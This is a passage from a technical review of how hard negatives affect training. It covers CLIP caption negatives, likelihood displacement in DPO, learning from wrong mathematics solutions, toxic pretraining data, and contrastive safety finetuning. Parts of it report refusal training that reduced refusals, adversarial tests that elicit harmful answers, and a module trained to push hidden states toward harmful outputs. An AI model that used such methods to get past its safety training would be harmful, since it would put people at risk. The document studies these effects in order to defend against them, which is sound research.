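In *Concrete Jungle*, Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They keep hard negatives and try to choose better ones. When selecting which word in a caption to change, their tool, ConcretePlant, favours the most concrete words, based on published human ratings. The language model Qwen3-32B then changes the word, and an image generator produces a picture to match the new caption.

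The reasoning is that changing a concrete word visibly changes the scene, so the original photograph no longer fits the caption if "kettle" becomes "vase". The photograph might still fit if "a cosy kitchen" becomes "a gloomy kitchen", and the new caption would then be wrongly labelled as a negative.

To test this, Im and colleagues built three training sets from COCO captions, changing concrete words in one, abstract words in another and randomly chosen words in the third. With the ordinary contrastive loss, the concrete set gave the best results on SugarCrepe, at 81.7% against 78.3% for random words and 78.0% for abstract ones. On SugarCrepe++ with pictures, it scored 65.1% against 63.4% for each of the others. On what appears to be the text-only version, the three were within half a point of one another. Changing concrete words therefore gave an advantage in matching captions to pictures,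 but almost none in comparing captions with each other.

The concrete negatives were also easier. A separate, larger model picked the right caption 92% of the time in the concrete set and 84% in the abstract set. Evidently, a negative can be so close to the positive that a model learns little from it, even when it is not a false negative.

The generated pictures may help for another reason, which Im and colleagues don't test. Every altered caption is a negative for the original photograph but a positive for its own generated picture. A model that gave low scores to all altered captions would therefore be penalised on half of its positive pairs. A model could still learn to match the style of generated pictures with the style of altered captions, so the shortcut is harder to use but still available.

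Im and colleagues also changed the loss. They found that in batches of 1,024, easy negatives received at least 72% of the gradient, simply because there were so many of them. Their remedy adds a margin $m$ to the hard negative's score inside the softmax, which multiplies its weight relative to the other negatives by $e^m$. The margin depends on the concreteness $c$ of the changed word:

$$m=\frac{4}{1+e^{(4-c)/0.15}}-2$$

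At the concrete set's average rating of 4.77, the margin is close to 2, and the hard negative is weighted about seven times as heavily as it would be with no margin. At the abstract set's average of 3.81, the margin is about −1.1, and the weight falls to about a third. Most of the improvement came from the choice of words. On the concrete set, varying the margin with the rating raised the average over three compositional benchmarks only from 53.9 to 54.2, and a fixed margin of 1 reached 54.1.

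### Negatives that exist only as vectors

*What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) constructs hard negatives directly from the vectors in a batch rather than writing them as sentences. This avoids the stylistic cues that give away altered captions, but nobody can check that a vector is really negative by reading it.

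Several obvious ways to construct negatives failed. Mixing the image's vector with a wrong caption's vector gives a result too close to the right answer. Pushing a wrong caption's vector further from the image makes it so unlike a real caption that the model rejects it easily. Mixing the vectors of a wrong caption and the correct one gives a partly correct "negative", similar to the false negatives in text retrieval. Mixing two wrong captions' vectors worked, as did adding a little random noise to a single wrong caption's vector, and a method called SNAP combines the two.

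The models were trained from scratch on only about 1.7 million images, so their ImageNet accuracy was low. Ordinary CLIP training reached 10.4%. Using all six recipes together, including those that mix images with text, lowered this to 7.6%. SNAP reached 11.0%, but only with a fixed temperature, because training otherwise quickly drove the temperature to its limit. With the same fixed temperature and no synthetic negatives, accuracy was 10.1%.

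Giakoumoglou and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the hard negatives already in the batch, but accuracy reached only 10.5%. They therefore favour adding synthetic negatives, whereas Im and colleagues reweight existing ones. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was best with 64 synthetic negatives per query and fell to 4.3% with 512. Their evaluation covers retrieval and classification, which are weak tests of whether a model accepts paraphrases.

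### What the finetuned models lose

The 2026 studies also suggest different amounts of damage from hard negatives. Pham and colleagues report that NegCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 7.6 points below CLIP's, and that CE-CLIP, another model finetuned on hard negatives, is 23 points below CLIP. Im and colleagues instead fit a linear classifier to each model's image vectors. NegCLIP then scored about the same as CLIP (43.4% against 43.1%), and CE-CLIP scored higher, at 46.0%.

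A linear classifier learns a direction for each kind of object from labelled pictures, so it doesn't use the text encoder, but zero-shot classification relies on the text encoder to put the name "kettle" near pictures of kettles. CE-CLIP's image vectors evidently still distinguish the objects, perhaps better than before, but the vectors for the names no longer match them as well.

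## What happens when a generative model is trained against near-miss answers?

A generative model's probabilities over all possible answers must sum to 1. If training makes a near-miss answer less likely, other answers have to become more likely, and the correct one isn't always among them. An image-text model scores each caption separately, so training can lower a near miss's score without raising any other caption's.

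### Preference training as a contrast

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a common way to teach a chat assistant which answers people prefer. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, give the loss, which for one example is

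$$\ell=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model made before DPO began. As before, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often 0.1.

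The DPO loss is InfoNCE with one positive and one negative, since $-\log\sigma(a-b)$ equals $-\log\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b}$. The prompt is the anchor, and an answer's score depends on how much its probability has changed since training began. The negative in DPO is a complete answer, whereas the built-in negatives of next-token training are single tokens.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, point out that losses of this kind depend only on the margin between the log probabilities of the two answers. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 0.4. The loss is the same whether training moves them to 0.5 and 0.05 or to 0.02 and 0.002, because the ratio is 10 to 1 in both cases. In the second case, answers outside the training pair end up with 97.8% of the probability.

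Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a model minimises the DPO loss, so does any model obtained by scaling the probabilities of all the answers in the preference data by the same factor and distributing the remaining probability among other answers in any way.

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for when the preferred answer becomes less probable even as its margin over the rejected answer grows. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

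### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues studied displacement in the simplest possible setting, using prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred one-word answer, then applied DPO to a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

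| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
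| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The largest fall in probability in the table came from training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No", but it was harmless because the probability went to other forms of "yes". These forms differ only in capitalisation or a leading space, which makes them separate tokens. When the two answers were close in meaning, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. In these examples, similarity in meaning had a clearer effect on where the probability went than on how much moved.

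An invented example shows how this can happen. A language model computes each token's score as the dot product of its current hidden state, a vector of activations, and that token's output vector. These scores then go into the softmax. Suppose there are only three tokens, with output vectors No = (−1, 0), Never = (−2, 0.5) and Yes = (1, 0).

To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of No minus Never, which is (1, −0.5). A step equal to this vector lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2.25, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1.25, as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The table starts from a hidden state of (−1, −2), at which "No" and "Never" are equally likely.

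| Steps taken | Hidden state | P(No) | P(Never) | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, −2) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| ½ | (−0.5, −2.25) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 1 | (0, −2.5) | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 2 | (1, −3) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

After two steps, the model prefers "No" to "Never" by about 12 to 1 and almost always answers "Yes". "Never" lies further from "Yes" than "No" does, so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

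The illustration keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training also moves the vector for "No" towards the hidden state and the vector for "Never" away from it, which helps raise the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues show that a large dot product between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens works against this effect, as do likely tokens whose vectors lie in the direction of the difference between those two vectors.

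In the table, the probability of "No" rises before it falls. Jian and colleagues observed the same pattern when they applied DPO to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. This may explain why Kim and colleagues found that training on one pair raised the preferred answer's probability. They measured the effect of a single step, while Razin and colleagues looked for the largest fall during training.

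### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer answers, Jian and colleagues derive a condition for when a small training step will lower the preferred answer's probability. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities, that is, the directions in which changing the model's parameters would raise each one fastest. The change in the preferred answer's probability is then a positive number times

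$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The preferred answer therefore loses probability when its gradient overlaps strongly with that of the rejected answer. The margin in log probability still grows.

Jian and colleagues make the stronger claim that the difference between the two probabilities can't shrink either. The OLMo result contradicts this. "No" started at a probability of 0.85 and fell by 0.84, while "Never" started at 0.15 at most and so couldn't have fallen by more than that.

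Razin and colleagues propose a similar measure that is easier to compute, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ is the corresponding sum for the rejected answer, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

For example, if $H_w$ is (3, 4), the score is −25 when the rejected answer's $H_l$ is (−4, 3), −1 when it is (4, 3) and 25 when it is (6, 8). The vector (6, 8) has the same direction as $H_w$ but twice the magnitude, as might happen if the rejected answer had twice as many tokens. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high scores often had longer rejected answers.

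The score was tested by training models on sets of 512 pairs chosen from different parts of the ranking. Preferred answers lost more log probability in sets with higher scores and gained log probability in the sets with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, and neither did the similarity of their final hidden states. A pair can therefore be a near miss in wording without causing displacement.

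### When refusal training made a model refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, using prompts from the SORRY-Bench collection. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a separate model judged whether each answer was a refusal. If only one was a refusal, it counted as the better answer. Otherwise, a reward model, which scores answers, chose between them.

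After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. These pairs tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling, and they rose more than with the usual remedy of keeping all the data and adding ordinary next-token training on the preferred answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again.

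These results are weaker evidence about true hard negatives than they might seem. If the aim is to teach refusal, a rejected refusal is a false negative, like the second refund request that a contrastive loss pushes away from the first. "Never" is also a way to disagree, so preferring "No" to it doesn't show a model where disagreement ends. But false negatives can't fully explain the results, because refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither answer was a refusal.

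Later work disputes both what causes displacement and how to fix it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the fact that DPO doesn't normalise the scores it gives answers, which leaves it unable to account fully for answers outside the training data. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, also traces the problem to how these losses produce gradients.

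*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the loss and reports less displacement, with standard benchmark results competitive with DPO's. It proves that its condition on the loss is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method keeps them in training and outperformed two earlier losses that add a term to support the preferred answer.

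### Learning mathematics from wrong solutions

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies found DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. Yet training on wrong answers can improve mathematical reasoning.

Much of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight solutions per problem. One version learned only from correct solutions and another only from wrong ones. The table shows the percentage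 of test problems solved in a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
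| both (GRPO, a standard method) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalising wrong solutions raised the one-attempt score on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, though the model never trained on a correct solution. Training on correct solutions alone made the model's solutions less varied, so it solved fewer problems over 256 attempts. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the lead of 53.3% over 46.7% is a difference of two problems.

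Zhu and colleagues explain the result by looking at how the penalty changes token scores. If a wrong solution contains token $y$, the penalty changes the scores in proportion to

$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\ \text{ for token } y,\qquad\quad \pi_v\,\pi_y\ \text{ for any other token } v$$

where $\pi$ is a token's current probability. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 0.5, the right one 0.3 and an absurd one 0.01. The score of the wrong token falls by 0.25 units, while those of the right and absurd tokens rise by 0.15 and 0.005. The model's existing beliefs therefore decide what replaces the error. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family.

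This analysis treats token scores as if training could change each one separately. Under that simplification, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" would raise the score of "No" and leave the score of "Yes" unchanged. But in the invented example, displacement occurs through the shared hidden state. The analysis leaves out that state, so it can't rule displacement out.

### Penalising the correct steps of a wrong solution

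Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a related problem in GRPO, which stands for group relative policy optimization. GRPO gives each solution a weight that depends on the fraction $p$ of solutions to the same problem that are correct:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\ \text{ if correct},\qquad\quad -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\ \text{ if wrong}$$

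If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one has a weight of −0.58. If six are correct, the weights are 0.58 and −1.73, so the penalty on each wrong solution grows as the model improves.

Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update for one problem at a time, then measured how the probability of the correct solutions had changed. Some became barely more likely and others became less likely, an effect they call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on wrong solutions, the gains were usually much larger.

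The problems with the smallest gains had wrong solutions that were almost right. One problem was to count the odd primes less than 30. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly but omits 29 when picking out the odd ones, so it reaches 8 instead of 9. This solution is a hard negative, and GRPO penalises all its tokens equally. Many of those tokens belong to steps that a correct solution also contains, so they are in effect false negatives.

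The proposed remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), estimates how much penalising each token would harm the correct solutions, based partly on the similarity of hidden states. It then reduces the penalty where it would do the most harm, on tokens such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the counting problem. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Correct solutions only | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
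|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 9.46 | – | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 23.06 | – | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | – | 33.88 | 36.30 |

Deng and colleagues tested leaving out the wrong solutions in only one model, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, so the penalties helped overall despite their side effect. NTHR improved every average, but the largest gain, in the 3B model, depends entirely on the small AMC benchmark, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. The same model's accuracy fell on two of the other benchmarks.

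### Are plausible errors better than obvious ones?

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared near misses with easier negatives on multiple-choice questions. They finetuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong answers, both with ordinary next-token training. Their system, Likra, picks the option with the largest difference between its log probabilities under the two copies.

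On ARC, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before finetuning and 66.3% after training on correct answers. Adding the copy of the model trained on wrong answers raised this to 81.2%. The wrong answers were other options for the same question, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound. Wrong answers from other science questions helped less. Even unrelated text such as "is playing the piano" raised accuracy to about 70%.

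Unrelated text also helps, which suggests that part of the improvement has little to do with the concept's boundary. Subtracting the second copy's log probability may correct for options that are likely only because their wording is common. Wrong options from the same question help more than unrelated text, and this is better evidence that near misses teach something specific. Likra can't easily generate text, so the experiment doesn't test whether near misses improve a model's free-form answers.

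In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested free-form answers. They trained a separate model to write well-formatted, convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They then applied DPO to models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, using these wrong solutions as the rejected answers and the models' own correct solutions as the preferred ones. The table gives average scores on five mathematics and two science benchmarks.

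| Source of rejected solutions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no DPO, reinforcement learning only | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| ordinary sampled errors | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| errors from a generator trained with a model as judge | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| plausible errors | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Plausible errors were the only kind that improved all three models, but by only 0.24 to 0.55 points. The abstract reports a gain of 2.03 points over models trained with reinforcement learning, but that figure matches the lead over a Qwen model that had ordinary finetuning on wrong solutions after reinforcement learning. The 7B model's entire improvement came from ARC, where its score rose from 85.7% to 90.4%, while its average on the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

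Another experiment shows how much correct labels matter. Di and colleagues applied DPO to the 7B model without prior reinforcement learning, and its average on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.28 to 34.53. When they removed the requirement that rejected solutions be wrong, the average fell to 26.99. The loss from false negatives, which are correct solutions treated as wrong, was thus about five times the gain from true near misses.

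### Why the same kind of training can help or harm

The refusal and mathematics experiments differ in the quality of their labels. A program can check that a solution ends in the wrong number, whereas a reward model's choice between two refusals does not show what separates a refusal from a non-refusal. Some checks, such as format rules, can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For such cases, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes penalising answers that fail and treating those that pass as unlabelled.

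The supply of negatives also differs. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model keeps writing new solutions, so an error stops being penalised once the model no longer makes it. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs and continues to push the rejected answer down after it has become rare. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss's gradient on the margin is still about 89% of its initial strength after the odds in favour of the preferred answer have grown tenfold. Fresh solutions don't fully prevent displacement, however, since Deng and colleagues found it in GRPO, which also uses them.

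The effect of penalising an answer also depends on which answer replaces it. A correct solution can lose probability harmlessly if another correct solution gains it, and Zhu and colleagues' accuracy scores count both as successes. But when a model that already refuses most unsafe requests becomes less likely to refuse, the alternative is often a harmful answer. This displacement can't happen in Likra, which trains separate copies of the model on correct and wrong answers.

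All these studies measure the effects of training through a model's outputs, which are only indirect evidence about its concept representations. In the invented example, the answer changes from "No" to "Yes" although the output vectors for both words stay fixed. Similarly, a model that stops refusing a request could still represent it as unsafe. CHES and NTHR use hidden states, but only to predict how answer probabilities will change.

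Improved answers also don't show whether training made the model's representations more robust. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have had the knowledge. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that penalising errors refines what a model already knows. On either account, training may have changed only how the model uses its representations. To find out, researchers would need to run the same probe tests before and after training, or train on the hidden states directly.

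## Does meeting the excluded cases give a cleaner internal representation?

A model's training text can contain the cases that a concept excludes, with or without an explicit signal that they are excluded. For example, a model trained on forum posts without such a signal learns to predict the insults in them like any other text. The signal can be a label that marks the insults as harmful, or a loss that pushes their activations away from those of harmless text. Researchers have examined the activations of models trained in each way.

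An insult is an excluded case for the concept "acceptable text" but a positive example of "toxic text". A linear probe doesn't distinguish between these concepts, since reversing the signs of $w$ and $b$ turns a detector of one into a detector of the other. Adding insults to the training text therefore provides negative examples of one concept and positive examples of the other.

### Why a rare concept may share its direction

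According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions will give some features overlapping directions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this particularly affects rare features.

Suppose a tiny model has only two directions for three kinds of message: refund requests (49% of messages), identity questions (49%) and abuse (2%). If refund requests and identity questions share a direction, the model can't tell them apart and will be wrong on at least 49% of all messages. If abuse shares a direction with refund requests instead, the model can treat both as refund requests and be wrong on only 2%. Training that reduces the average error would favour the second arrangement. But steering the model away from abuse would then also steer it away from refund requests.

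Li and colleagues measure this overlap as entanglement. If each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

The value is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others and 1 for a direction on the same line as another. Three evenly spaced directions in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If one points to 0° and the others to 80° and 100°, the first has an entanglement of only 0.17, but the other two rise to 0.94. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, and $N>M$, the most entangled feature can never score below

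$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

One experiment tested the effect of frequency by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences. Three random processes generated the sequences from the same four symbols, which gave 12 features to fit into four dimensions. For these numbers, the formula gives a minimum of 0.43 for the most entangled feature. When one process supplied less data than the other two, its features were more entangled than those of the other two, which averaged about 0.8. The gap narrowed as that process's share of the data grew.

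### Adding toxic text to pretraining

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of text from the C4 web collection, but the share of posts from the forum 4chan, which they treat as almost entirely toxic, ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points. They ran the training twice for each mixture. They did not measure entanglement in these models, so the evidence for a cleaner representation comes from probes and steering.

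Linear probes measured how well each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens, distinguished toxic from non-toxic text. The probes used about 9,000 statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset with human toxicity ratings. Their average accuracy was about one point higher in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the one trained without any (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), and more heads were especially accurate. Because ToxiGen doesn't come from 4chan, the source of the toxic training text, the probes can't have succeeded just by recognising the forum's style. But with only two training runs per mixture, a one-point difference is modest evidence.

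For the steering test, Li and colleagues pushed the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model continued a prompt. An automatic rater scored the continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. The last column for each model shows its loss in predicting ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

| Steering | Clean model, ToxiGen | Clean model, RealToxicityPrompts | Clean model, loss | 10% toxic, ToxiGen | 10% toxic, RealToxicityPrompts | 10% toxic, loss |
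|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text wrote more toxic continuations than the clean model, but it wrote less toxic ones at every steering strength. But strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. If training on toxic text had made the direction less entangled, steering should have done less damage, so the larger increase in loss doesn't fit that explanation well.

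Medium steering of the model trained on toxic text and strong steering of the clean model give similar losses (2.85 and 2.88), so it is fairer to compare the models at these settings. The model trained on toxic text then scores much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The prompting results give more consistent support. When the prompt asked for respectful, non-toxic text, the model trained on toxic text scored lower on both sets (29.07 against 32.12 and 24.84 against 31.00), with the same loss.

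Steering worked best with 10% toxic text. Above that proportion, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered clean model. The best proportion depended on the method. After preference training with DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest at 15%.

The experiment doesn't show that the toxic content itself caused the difference. Total training text grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the proportion of 4chan text rose, and no model was trained on the same amount of extra clean text or harmless forum posts instead. Li and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of tokens only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. They also studied only one concept, one source of toxic text and one small model, so the 10% figure may not apply elsewhere.

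### Frequency without contrast

More instances of a concept may be enough to give it a cleaner direction, even without contrast. Merullo, Smith and colleagues found this pattern for facts, such as which instrument a musician plays, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They fitted a linear map for each kind of fact, from the model's activations for the subject ("Miles Davis") to those for the answer ("trumpet"). They then used the map to edit the subject's activations and checked whether the model gave the intended new answer.

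The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer had appeared together in pretraining. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held regardless of how early in training a model reached that number.

Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. A model can therefore answer well without a clean linear representation. Merullo and colleagues didn't change how often any fact appeared, so they can't rule out other differences between common and rare facts. But repeated statements of a fact are positive examples, so their results give no reason to think a clean direction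 requires near misses.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) ran nearly the opposite of Li and colleagues' experiment. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Linear probes could still distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as in models trained on unfiltered text, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

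Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This separation would be enough to recognise medicine but not to tell its branches apart. It also wouldn't be enough to recognise toxicity, because the words in an insult often occur in harmless text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) speculate that exposure to bad examples helps a model control general tendencies such as toxicity but isn't needed to suppress precise scientific knowledge.

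If that explanation is right, exposure to excluded cases matters most when they closely resemble the included ones. A page of drug names is an easy negative for "ordinary text" because a model can detect that it is unusual without training on medical text. An insult made of everyday words is a hard negative because it differs from ordinary text only in how the words are used.

### Labelling harmful text during pretraining

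In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added an explicit signal to the training text. They marked harmful passages with a special tag, rewrote others to explain why the content was harmful, and turned some into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The model still trained by predicting the next token, but it could also learn to predict the tag and the explanations.

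In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the marked and rewritten text at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. Until then, each model saw only text rated safe. Linear probes on the final layer separated safe from harmful text more cleanly the earlier this material appeared, especially when it included the tags.

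All the models had the same token budget, so the improvement can't come from a larger training set. It could still come from the amount of safety material, since models that started on it earlier also trained on more of it. The extra benefit of the tags is some evidence that the signal matters, but even the version without tags contained refusals and explanations of harm. The probes may also overstate the improvement, because their labels came from the same safety ratings used to prepare the pretraining data.

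The model with the cleanest separation was not always the safest. With ordinary text generation, the pretrained models that were first given this material after 20% or 60% of training produced the fewest harmful continuations, and the model trained only on safe text produced the most. The model given this material from the start did best only with a search procedure that discards continuations likely to lead to the harm tag. That procedure directly uses the learned association, while ordinary generation may not.

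### A contrastive loss on hidden states

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, applied the explicit signal directly to the hidden states. They finetuned Llama 3 8B, a chat model, on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful request-answer pairs, and kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

Let $h_b$ and $h_h$ be the original hidden states for a harmless and a harmful pair, and $h'_b$ and $h'_h$ the states in the model under training. Let $\bar h'$ be the average of the new harmful states in the batch. The two main terms of the loss are

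$$\mathcal L_b=\max\big(0,\;d(h_b,h'_b)-d(h'_b,\bar h')+m_b\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_h=\max\big(0,\;d(h'_h,\bar h')-d(h'_h,h_h)+m_h\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance (the method allows a different one in each place) and $m_b$ and $m_h$ are margins. The first term keeps harmless states near their original positions and away from the harmful average. The second gathers harmful states together and moves them away from where they started. This is a triplet loss, a contrastive loss that compares one distance to a positive with one distance to a negative. A further term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

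For example, suppose a harmless state has moved 0.2 from its original position and the margin is 0.5. If it lies 1.0 from the harmful average, the first term is zero, since 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 is negative. If it lies 0.4 away, the term is 0.3 and training keeps pushing it away from that average. This term therefore acts mainly on harmless texts that the model places near harmful ones.

A second version adds hard negatives, here meaning harmful states that closely resemble harmless ones. Ordinary harmful requests may be too easy, because the chat model already refuses most of them. Simko and colleagues therefore trained an extra module to alter the hidden states so that the model would give harmful answers, and used these altered states as negatives.

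They compared both versions with circuit breakers and RepBend, two earlier methods that also change hidden states. The table shows results from the hardest of three adversarial tests, which covered 41 harmful behaviours. Two automatic judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, classified answers as harmful or not. The last two columns show accuracy on mathematics problems and general knowledge.

| Model | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, HarmBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
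|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 90.2% | 100% | 75.4% | 63.7% |
| circuit breakers | 29.3% | 90.2% | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| RepBend | 39.0% | 73.2% | 49.1% | 60.3% |
| triplet loss | 12.2% | 65.9% | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| triplet loss with hard negatives | 4.9% | 75.6% | 74.9% | 63.4% |

The triplet loss made the model more robust than either earlier method on this test and only slightly reduced its general ability. The largest drop reported for either version was 1.84 points, on open-ended questions that test truthfulness. But these benchmarks aren't designed to detect oversensitivity. That would require testing the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way may become incoherent if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

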